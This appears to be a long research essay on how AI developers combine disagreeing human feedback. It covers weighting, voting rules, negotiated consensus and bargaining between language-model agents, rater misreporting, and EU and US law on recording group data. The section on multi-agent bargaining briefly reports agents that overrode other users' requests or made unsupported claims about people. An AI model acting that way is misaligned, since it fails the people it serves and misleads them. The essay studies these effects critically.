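The paper's main example is the inclusivity of Vivian Avenue.

| Group | Rating | Starting weight | Weight after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA2+ people | 3.0 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| People with disabilities | 2.0 | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| Elderly women | 1.7 | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Elderly men | 2.0 | 16.7% | 10.1% |
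| Young men | 2.0 | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| Young women | 1.7 | 16.7% | 18.2% |

The starting average is 2.067. The LGBTQIA2+ group's score is 0.933 points from that average, which is half of the six groups' combined distance, so its weight doubles. The weighted score rises to 2.224, closer to the 2.6 that participants had agreed on in discussion.

This example isn't typical. Across all 80 combinations of street and criterion in the paper, the method moved the score towards the discussed one in 31, moved it away in 42, and made no difference in seven. A closer match to the discussed score also isn't necessarily fairer, since Rue de la Commune got full marks for accessibility after discussion.

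The larger problem is that distance from the average doesn't measure exclusion. The LGBTQIA2+ group gained weight on Vivian Avenue because it found the street more inclusive than everyone else did. The two groups that found it least inclusive gained only about 1.5 percentage points each.

The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the elderly women had reported 1.0 instead of 1.7, their weight after one round would have been 28% instead of 18%, and the score would have been 1.98 instead of 2.22. The same exaggeration would have moved a simple average half as far.

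The average identity-preservation index hides what happens to the dissenting group. On Vivian Avenue, the average is 84% after two rounds of weight changes because the code rounds every rating to a whole number, which gives five of the six groups the same rating as the consensus and an index of 100%. The LGBTQIA2+ group's index starts at 43% and falls to 13% and then 4%. Its recorded preferences almost vanish even though its weight roughly doubles. The index doesn't affect the weights or the score, so a low value doesn't trigger any correction.

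Mushkani and colleagues call for combining corrective weighting with bargaining, using starting weights that favour historically marginalised groups and "power-sensitive" rules that keep those groups influential throughout a negotiation. In the prototype, however, the starting weights soon lose their effect. If the people with disabilities had started with half the weight on Vivian Avenue, they would have had 26% after one round and 18% after two, because their rating was close to the average. If there are only two groups, such as M and E, and their ratings differ, each has half the weight after one round, whatever the starting weights. To last, the correction would have to be applied in every round, for instance as the exponent w in the weighted Nash formula. E would also need a disagreement point better than P.

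### Vetoes and missed deals between language-model agents

Mushkani and colleagues suggest that a language-model agent could negotiate for each group, but leave testing to future work. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested a simple version in which three agents running on the same model each tried to get the best payoff for an invented group. One agent chose the only plan that went to a vote. If the plan failed, every group received a fixed payoff, the disagreement point.

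In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two conditions, GPT-4.1 agents passed 15 of 24 plans by majority vote. All 15 left one group worse off than if the vote had failed. When the rule required unanimity, no plan left a group worse off, but only two of 24 passed.

Unanimity produced so few agreements mainly because the proposers rarely offered plans that helped everyone. Ali studied this in 60 further games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. In one game, the three groups would have received 41, 42 and 42 points if they failed to agree. The second group's agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but only the proposer could put it to a vote. The proposer instead offered 77, 33 and 71, and the second agent vetoed it, which saved its group nine points.

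In all 60 games, the agent whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only six games ended with one. That number rose to 31 when the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. Even then, the proposer offered a mutually beneficial plan no more often than a random choice would have. If the request from the group that stood to lose had been put to a vote, such a plan would have been offered in every game. This supports Iris Marion Young's view that oppressed groups need a right to make proposals as well as a veto.

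A veto is worth only as much to a group as the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the groups fail to agree. The second group's veto kept 42 points for it, but in the town, E's veto would keep P, which is worth nothing to E.

Separate agents may also do worse than a single one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba with simulated users on everyday tasks, such as placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A single mediator might avoid some of these failures, but E would then have no agent of its own.

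### Whether such agents represent anyone

Ali gave the agents exact payoffs, but an agent bargaining for a real group has to learn what people want, and a short conversation may not be enough. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked to an AI model for about five minutes about their taste in books, and agents then traded books for them. The agents' rankings of ten books matched the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

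Training an agent on people's own words may work better. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,828 participants' critiques of draft group statements from the Habermas Machine experiments. The models then wrote critiques on behalf of people who weren't in the training data, based on those people's written opinions.

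Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative as one that leads the group to an equally good outcome for the person, even if it doesn't use the person's words. The trained models did well by this test. Replacing people's real critiques with the models' critiques caused little or no loss in people's predicted agreement with the final statement, while untrained models did significantly worse. But another model predicted the agreement, and Jarrett and colleagues say future work should have people judge their digital representatives.

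Judging a representative by outcomes can also hide poor representation of dissenters. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's critique, an AI judge found the final statements about equally similar to the originals whichever model had written the replacement. They suspect this was because the AI mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If a procedure ignores a dissenter, a representative that leaves out the objection will appear to do no harm. In one case, a participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model left this out and endorsed the draft, while the larger one kept the objection.

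Agents also differ in bargaining skill, which Nash assumed to be equal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more on average than sellers with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had both models, in different rounds, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A group with a weaker agent might therefore get a worse deal without noticing.

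A capable agent may still concede too much. According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, some of the more cooperative agents in the book experiment knowingly accepted lower-ranked books so that everyone would get one. That may be admirable when only a book is at stake. But if E's agent gave up the account of the expulsion to keep the talks friendly, it would give away something only E had the right to concede.

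Bias in the training data could make such concessions more likely. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) warns that models trained on records of human negotiations reproduce the power imbalances in them. The agents' shared habits may also affect the outcome. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents played a game in which pairs develop common ways of describing things. Groups with a large share of agents converged on the agents' conventions, which were more abstract and less tied to real-world comparisons. If agents for M and E agreed on a text, some of the agreement might come from their shared model.

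Even an accurate and skilful agent needs permission to bind the people it acts for. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations that help to design better procedures, not as substitutes for human accountability. Anthropic has reportedly explored having users sign a document confirming an agent's task and the rules it must follow. One person can sign such a document, but a group like E would first have to decide who may sign for it, and members who disagree with the majority would need a say in that decision.

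## Experiments that compare the rules on the same data

Studies of weighting, deliberation and bargaining use different people, tasks and measures, so they don't show which rule works best. A better test applies several rules to the same judgements. In the most extensive experiment of this kind, Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on ratings from people in the United States and Germany.

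### Five treatments of the same ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each one on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs had about 3.1 raters on average. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

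Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. This figure includes any difference on a five-point scale, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it overstates how often they disagreed about whether a response was toxic.

The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used DPO to train seven open models on each. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored their answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average fall in that score from before training to after.

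| Treatment of disagreement | Toxicity labels per response | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | About 3.1 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater chosen at random | 1 | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full consensus | 1, for about 15% of responses | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as consensus filtering did. They conclude that disagreement is useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer.

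But the training sets differed in size. According to the appendix, requiring full consensus leaves fewer examples, but it doesn't give the number. Judging by the rate of disagreement, about 260 responses had unanimous ratings, compared with 5,475 individual ratings in the full set. DPO also learns from pairs of a better and a worse response, so the number of usable examples may have been smaller still. The poor result for consensus filtering could therefore come mostly from a shortage of data. Training on 260 randomly chosen responses would have shown how much the shortage mattered. Even so, a developer who filters this way and doesn't collect more ratings would face the same shortage.

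The larger number of labels may also explain why keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. Using one random rater per response gives each view the same expected share of the labels as keeping every rating, but it reduced toxicity by 0.096 less, probably because it left only a third as many labels. That gap is larger than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and majority voting.

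Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, although it produced only one label per response. An average of three ratings measures a response more precisely than a single rating. The results therefore fit the simple explanation that training works better with more information about each response. This is a good reason to keep disagreement in the data, but it doesn't show that the outvoted raters' views caused the improvement.

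The experiment was also an unusual test of majority voting. When three raters chose three different answers, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", no answer had a majority, so the researchers picked one of the three at random. When a response had only two raters and they differed, majority voting was the same as random selection. This may be why the two treatments had such similar results.

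The 0.039 figure measures consensus filtering, so it is not evidence about negotiated consensus.

### Toxicity as a yardstick

Lower toxicity doesn't show whose preferences a model has learned. In the town-history example, P, C and R would probably all get toxicity scores near zero, although P leaves out the expulsion and R doesn't answer the question. A model could score zero for toxicity and still give E its worst outcome every time.

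Ali and colleagues also found that models trained only on the ratings for emotional awareness became less toxic by about 0.146, the same reduction as training on one random toxicity rating per response produced. Toxicity can therefore fall this much in a model that hasn't learned from anyone's judgement of what is toxic.

The training algorithm had a large effect too. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on a combined set of toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020, a larger difference than the one between keeping all ratings and majority voting.

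The rating scale mattered less. When the researchers merged the five points into three, the reduction in toxicity was 0.225 instead of 0.242. With two points it was 0.198, but they had dropped the neutral ratings, which again made the dataset smaller. On a general-knowledge test of 1,000 questions, none of the five ways of handling disagreement changed the seven models' average score by more than about one percentage point.

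### Models trained on one group's feedback

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on feedback from different groups, with the same number of ratings from each group in a pair.

| Groups compared | Measure | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with white raters' feedback |
| Liberal and conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberal raters' feedback |
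| Women and men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's feedback |

The differences were statistically significant across the seven models. But all seven learned from the same samples of raters, so their agreement can't rule out a chance difference between the samples. The dataset had only 138 Black participants. Each person rated five randomly drawn responses, so Black participants could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and Black and white raters had probably judged mostly different responses.

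The groups also rated responses differently in the survey. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The main text presents these figures as differences in ratings, but the appendix shows that they are odds ratios, which usually look larger.

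A developer who wanted the highest score for emotional awareness would have a reason to leave out Black and conservative raters. Including a group is therefore a different aim from improving a chosen metric. The metric reflects a view of what a good answer is, and a group that holds another view will tend to lower the score. If a judge scored town histories for cheerfulness, E's comparisons would lower the model's score, because C mentions the expulsion. Ali and colleagues argue that inclusion improves safety rather than competing with it, but these results show that the two can conflict when someone else chooses the metric.

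Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the survey responses than white participants did. They might also have scored the model trained on their feedback higher than GPT-4o-mini did, but the study didn't ask them to rate it.

People within each of these groups also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

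| Group | Agreement on toxicity |
|---|---|
| Black raters | 0.44 |
| Liberal raters | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| White raters | 0.35 |
| Conservative raters | 0.33 |

These values are far from the unanimity of M and E. A model trained on "Black feedback" learns a mixture of views, and its answers may not suit many of the people who gave that feedback. The figures also cover only toxicity, but the models for ethnicity and politics learned from ratings of emotional awareness, on which agreement could be higher or lower.

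### A judge that agrees more with some groups

An AI judge may agree more with some groups than with others. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o-mini's judgements with about 220,000 human ones from five datasets on offensive or hateful language. The table shows the correlation between the model's labels and each group's average labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

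| Dataset | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The model and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both matched white raters better in every dataset. No other demographic difference was consistent. For example, both models were closer to women's judgements in four datasets but to men's in the fifth. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also found that language models' labels tended to be closer to white people's than to Black people's.

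Part of the gap may be statistical, because Black raters were a small minority in most of these datasets, and an average over fewer people is noisier, which lowers its correlation with anything else. Alipour and colleagues also found that gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether the model matched an individual rater. The difficulty of the text, the rater's general sensitivity and agreement within the rater's group explained much more.

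This evidence is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o-mini was neutral between models trained on white and Black raters' feedback, but it concerns offensive language, so it doesn't prove that the judge was biased when it scored emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues checked the judge against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be between 75% and 95%, and overall agreement with experts can't show whether the errors favour one group.

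Using human judges doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which crowdworkers and screened experts had judged the same 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. The two groups disagreed on between 2.5% and 29.8% of items, depending on the counting method, yet they ranked the six models identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time. Comparing only a few models can therefore hide the effect of choosing different judges.

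The rule for combining a judge's verdicts matters less when there is only one judge. Sana and colleagues, who trained models on feedback from demographically selected panels, combined GPT-5.2's rankings of their smallest models using the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules. All three rules put the models in the same order. This confirms that the judge was fairly consistent, but not that people would agree with it.

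### Voting rules and softer labels

Other experiments vary the voting rule more systematically. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues used DPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on one set of judgements combined in five ways. Four language models served as the annotators. The test measured how often the trained model preferred the right response in 200 comparisons on which the annotators had agreed.

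| Aggregation method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.5% |
| Borda | 78.5% |
| Condorcet | 79.5% |
| Copeland | 81.5% |
| Fuzzy aggregation | 85.5% |

All four voting rules choose the response that most annotators prefer when an item has only two responses, so similar results are unsurprising. Copeland's three-point lead over majority voting amounts to six test items.

Fuzzy aggregation, the researchers' own method, uses the strength of each judgement. It converts "A is slightly better" to a range from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, and "A is clearly better" to a range from 0.8 to 1, then combines the ranges into a single degree of preference. When Pan and colleagues also changed the DPO loss so that a preference of 0.7 counted as 70% support for one response and 30% for the other, accuracy rose to 90%.

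The gain was similar with human annotators, from 79.5% with majority labels to 90% with the full method. Softening every label by the same amount gave at most 74%, so the gain came from softening labels according to how much annotators disagreed.

This supports keeping information about disagreement, but not the claim that the method protects minorities. One step in the method gives less weight to annotators whose answers are far from the group's typical answer, and none to those beyond a certain distance. The accuracy test covers only items on which people agreed. For disputed items, the scoring rewards predictions close to 50%, whatever the actual split. In the town-history pool, a model that predicted an even split between P and C would get a perfect score, even though 80% of raters prefer P.

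Classifier studies give less encouraging results. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using majority labels, soft labels or each person's separate labels. Keeping the disagreement in the labels did more to change which comments the models and people agreed on than to increase their overall agreement. The effect was clear mainly on the Egyptian test data, and neither alternative to majority labels produced models that reliably identified the disputed comments. These results are broadly consistent with the HateXplain study, in which soft labels made models less overconfident but no more accurate.

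A larger change is to let people accept several responses instead of choosing one. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79.4% of the prompts, at least two people accepted more than one response. The three response options ranked A, B, C when each prompt had a single winner, but B, A, C when every response with two-thirds support counted.

The same change would help E. If every rater in the town-history example accepts their two highest-ranked responses, everyone in the original pool accepts C, 80% accept P and 20% accept R. C then wins without any weighting, although 80% of raters prefer P.

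### Different weights on the same data

Srewa and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it on survey answers from many countries, treating each country as a group with its own reward model. They compared taking the lowest, the highest or the average of the groups' rewards with using their own weighted combination, which favours poorly matched groups. They report that their method was consistently the fairest and kept average performance competitive.

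Their fairness index is

index = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' rewards / average reward)²),

averaged over questions. With two groups whose rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, the index is 0.98, so a score near 1 can conceal a substantial gap. The index is also 1 if the model serves every group equally badly. The method uses its special weights only when the index falls below 0.9. With two groups, that happens only if one group's reward is less than half the other's.

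In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared weights without training a model on preferences. They had language models predict how demographic groups in 131 countries would answer survey questions, then combined the same predictions in three ways. For two of the four models, the table shows the average distance between the combined predictions and the real national answers (lower is better).

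| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 0.2750 | 0.2884 |
| Equal for every group | 0.2681 | 0.2869 |
| Higher for smaller groups | 0.2682 | 0.2870 |

Population weights did worst at predicting the population's answers. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be less accurate for larger groups, so population weights gave more influence to the worse predictions. The weights were also approximate because the researchers, lacking better data, multiplied the shares for each trait as if age, religion and education were unrelated.

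The result does not support corrective weighting, because the weights that favoured smaller groups were almost equal. Each group's weight was proportional to one minus its population share, and there were about 32 groups per question. A group with 1% of the population therefore got about 3.2% of the weight, and one with 10% got about 2.9%. This small difference explains the nearly identical scores.

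Eckman and colleagues, in their PAIR experiments, and Sana and colleagues, in their panels, also compared weighted with unweighted training, but they aimed to match a population. Neither team gave a historically excluded group more than its share.

### Corrective weighting against negotiated consensus

No published study appears to have compared corrective weighting with negotiated consensus on the same dispute and asked the affected groups to judge the results. Mushkani's study comes closest on the difference between individual and joint judgements. The scores Montréal residents gave streets after discussion weren't simply averages of their individual scores, because discussion led them to reinterpret the criteria and notice different details. But Mushkani didn't train one model on the individual scores and another on the scores given after discussion.

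In a separate workshop, people preferred the image model trained on local preferences over the original in 33.3% of comparisons. The workshop shows that developers can ask local people instead of an AI judge, but it tested only one way of combining preferences.

A direct comparison would use one pool of raters and one set of prompts. The developer would train one model on the raters' comparisons, with extra weight for the excluded group, and another on responses that the same raters had negotiated. The two training sets should be the same size. Members of each group would then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the researchers would report each group's judgments separately.

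Negotiation can also produce new responses, which complicates the comparison. In the town-history example, discussion might produce D, the history that both groups value at 0.9. But if D were already among the options, it would win without negotiation under the Borda rule with population weights (60% for M and 40% for E, instead of the rater pool's 80% and 20%). With 100 weighted votes per pair, D would score 200, P and C 180 each, and R 40. The experiment therefore needs a third model, trained on weighted comparisons that include the negotiated responses. Otherwise, researchers could attribute a benefit to negotiation when it came from having a better option.

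The separate verdicts matter because the groups may disagree about the winner. If corrective weighting produced C and negotiation produced D, members of E would prefer C, which they value at 1, while members of M would prefer D, because they value C at only 0.7. The result of a pooled vote would then depend on how many people from each group took part.

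## What each rule costs in data, labour and legal permission

Majority voting needs the least information about raters, weighting needs the most, and negotiation requires the most time from people. Nobody has compared all the rules' results.

### Data, time and computation

| Requirement | Majority voting | Weighting | Negotiated consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements per item | Usually 3 or more | 1 is enough | No fixed number |
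| Link between a rater's answers | Not needed | Needed to give each rater a set total weight | Needed during the process |
| Demographic records | Not needed | Each rater's group | Needed to invite a balanced group |
| Population statistics | Not needed | Each group's share; corrective weights also need a multiplier | Each group's share, if the participants should match the population |
| People's time | Grows with the number of raters per item | More raters, to make up for lost precision | 28 interviews of 40 to 90 minutes in Montréal; 38,252 votes from 1,002 people for Anthropic's public constitution |
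| Computation beyond ordinary training | Almost none | Almost none | Drafting statements and predicting votes, if a language model mediates |
| If the population changes | New votes, unless the developer kept the individual ones | New weights and retraining | New talks |

A developer who can pay for 30,000 judgements can label 30,000 comparisons with one rater each, or 10,000 by majority vote among three raters. Weighting doesn't require several raters per item, but it reduces the effective sample size. In the town-history example, matching the precision of 100 equally weighted raters takes 125 raters with population weights, and 156 if each member of E counts four times as much as a member of M.

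Negotiating principles takes much less labour than negotiating a response to each prompt, because a single agreed principle can guide training on thousands of prompts. However, principles leave more of the disagreement for the model to resolve.

Under any rule, developers may also need to ask raters the same questions more than once to check that their answers are stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether answers are real preferences before deciding how to combine them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the check matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and some would have changed because fewer raters remained.

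### What one comparison per rater can't reveal

In the town-history pool, 80% of raters choose P over C. The same figure could come from a pool without groups, in which each person chooses P 80% of the time. Telling the two pools apart takes two answers from each person.

| Two answers from the same rater | Two firm groups | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|
| P both times | 80% | 64% |
| One of each | 0% | 32% |
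| C both times | 20% | 4% |

The difference matters to a developer who cares how evenly a model serves people. One egalitarian objective subtracts the standard deviation of people's utilities from their average. With the population's 60/40 split, P scores 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11 and C scores 0.82 − 0.15 = 0.67. Calculating the standard deviation requires knowing whether the same people lose out each time.

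*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to measure how utility varies between people. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. One comparison is also enough to do this if people respond only when they have a strong preference.

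These results depend on strong assumptions. Everyone's utility must be a weighted sum of the same known features, with the weights scaled so that nobody cares more overall than anyone else. The developer must also be able to choose any direction and find a pair of responses that differ in that direction. Gölz and colleagues' more pessimistic result about average utility allows some people to be nearly indifferent.

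The second comparison may require almost nothing extra, because most raters already judge many items. Ge and colleagues note, however, that datasets typically don't keep rater identifiers. A column of pseudonyms would link each rater's answers without recording anyone's ethnicity or politics.

Asking people for more informative answers could also help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that disagreement can come from lasting differences between people, from a forced choice that hides indffierence, or from both. An and Du describe research arguing that choices between two responses may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences, and favouring richer answers, such as rankings of three. According to Halpern and colleagues, response times can reveal something about how strongly people feel, and asking for the best of three responses can reveal much more than asking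 for the better of two.

Some preferences don't show up in any single comparison. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives the example of two goods and two recipients. Someone who wants each recipient to get one good doesn't mind who gets which, so questions about one good at a time never reveal the preference. Single comparisons also miss the preference of a rater who wants the histories a model writes to give two groups fair attention overall.

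### The price of training directly on mixed preferences

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to train a policy on the average reward of several types of people, however many the developer collects. Standard DPO instead follows the Borda rule, so its result depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Changing those frequencies could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 survey questions and the winner for 136.

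Linked answers allow a partial correction. In the table of repeated answers, the share of raters who choose P both times, minus the square of the share who choose it on any one occasion, is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 for the firm groups and zero for the waverers. Shirali and colleagues use this measure of variation between people to adjust the DPO loss. In a small simulation, the adjustment moved the policy closer to the best one.

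An exact solution needs a judgement from every type of person on every item. Suppose one rater chooses response y over z 80% of the time, and a rater of another type chooses z 90% of the time. They agree on y in 8% of cases (0.8 × 0.1) and on z in 18% (0.2 × 0.9). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of these figures determines which response has the higher average reward and by how much. Training only on the cases where they agree therefore leads to the right policy, but it discards the other 74% of the data.

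Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable in direct training with more than three types of people. If a loss function depends only on the policies' probabilities and the raters' choices, it must ignore every item on which the types disagree to guarantee finding the right policy given enough data. The method also relies on people sometimes choosing the response they like less. If M and E always choose the response they prefer, they never agree about P and C, and the developer learns nothing about that pair.

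In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of rater, the method's reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test items, compared with 89.6% for standard training. But the researchers resampled the simulated answers to each item until all three types agreed, so the test leaves out the main cost, which is paying real raters for judgements that training then discards.

The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the data with the averages. This uses every comparison, but the developer has to identify the types and pay to train and store several models.

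Max-min rules need still more information, because adding ten points to all of one group's rewards can change which group appears worst off without changing any of that group's comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this ambiguity, although a bargaining formula can also avoid it by measuring each group's gain from an agreed disagreement point, since the ten points then cancel out.

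### Who gains by misreporting

Majority voting on a single pair of responses is hard to manipulate because nobody can gain by choosing the response they like less. Reward training is more vulnerable, since every comparison affects scores on a shared scale.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods for diverse preferences, including MaxMin-RLHF, can reward false reports. In the worst case, one rater can ruin a policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Wojtowicz and colleagues find less risk when raters can lie about which response they prefer but not about how strongly. In their model, reward training then approaches a rule under which lying doesn't help. Lying can still help in other settings. Under the Borda rule, for example, M could gain by pretending to prefer the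 refusal to C.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method never rewards raters for lying, its policy may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

They propose a partial defence that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of a response. Suppose M values mentioning the expulsion at −1 and E values it at +5. The average in the pool is 0.2, so the model should mention it. M could reverse this by reporting −2, which would lower the average to −0.6. The median is −1 when M reports honestly, even if E exaggerates, so neither group has a reason to lie. But the model then omits the expulsion, as it would under majority rule.

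Weighting also gives people a reason to misreport their identity. If five of the 80 members of M in the pool claim to belong to E, the developer records 75 members of M and 25 of E. Population weights then give the real members of E 32% of the total weight instead of 40%. The five false claims undo the correction, because P now beats C by 136 to 132 under the Borda rule.

Developers could recruit through community organisations that know their members, as Mushkani and colleagues did, but that takes time. They could also keep the weights secret until the ratings are complete. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead proposes checking quality by having users compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to those who prefer the stronger model's answers. This could catch careless raters, but it would also penalise a group with good reasons to prefer the weaker model.

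In negotiations, people can gain by pretending to need an agreement less than they do. If failed talks lead to a refusal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargain gives C 92.5% of the time. If E claims that a refusal is worth 0.8 to it instead of 0.5, the bargain gives C 98.5% of the time. Voting on statements has a similar weakness when it requires support from every group. At the threshold used for Anthropic's public constitution, a statement with 90% support in one opinion group fails if just over a fifth of the other group doesn't support it.

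### European law on recording group membership

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, but not age, gender or education. Developers can therefore weight raters by age under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but need an exception to weight them by ethnicity. Weighting by values may also need an exception, because answers to a values survey can reveal political or philosophical beliefs.

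The most obvious exception is explicit consent. But consent must be freely given, and it may not be if raters have to disclose their ethnicity to get work. Raters can also withdraw their consent later.

The EU's AI Act originally offered a further exception only to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which extends the exception to other AI systems and models. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

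Article 4a allows developers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The developer must also secure the sensitive data, limit its reuse and delete it once the bias has been corrected. Another law firm, DLA Piper, notes that developers must meet all of the safeguards.

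The deletion rule removes one of weighting's practical advantages. Recalculating weights takes little work if the developer still knows which group each rater belongs to. A developer who has deleted those records would have to ask the raters again or recruit new ones for the next model.

Population weighting fits the purpose of Article 4a fairly well if a skewed pool has caused a harmful bias in the model. A skewed pool may not be enough by itself, because the negotiating position described in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* referred to biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. Article 4a less clearly covers weights above a group's population share. A developer would have to argue that equal influence leaves such a bias in place, and pointing to past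 wrongs alone might not be enough.

The legal rules may change again. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU governments agreed in October on a negotiating position for a separate data law that would make more personal data available for AI training. The position has not yet changed the GDPR.

### American law on race and ideology

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9, so the main legal question there is how developers use group data. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination against employees, and Section 1981, a law from 1866, prohibits it in private contracts, which can include contracts with freelance raters. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated Section 1981. Developers who reserve paid rating work for one racial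 group or pay its members more therefore take a legal risk.

It is less clear whether these laws apply to weights. A member of M whose comparisons count for 0.75 gets the same work and pay as before, and so may find it hard to show a loss that the law recognises. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions rested on the Constitution's equal protection clause, which binds public bodies, and on Title VI, which binds recipients of federal funds, so it doesn't directly cover private AI training. A public university that weighted raters by race would be at greater risk than a private company.

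President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't mention rater weights. An agency might object to corrective weights intended as repair, while population weights are easier to defend as accurate measurement. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement partly through disclosure, so publishing the weights might help them comply.

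### What developers disclose

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that about 40 contractors supplied the training data and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Current documentation is often less detailed. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 says that workers on data platforms help with preference selection, but doesn't describe their backgrounds or explain how the company combines conflicting judgements.

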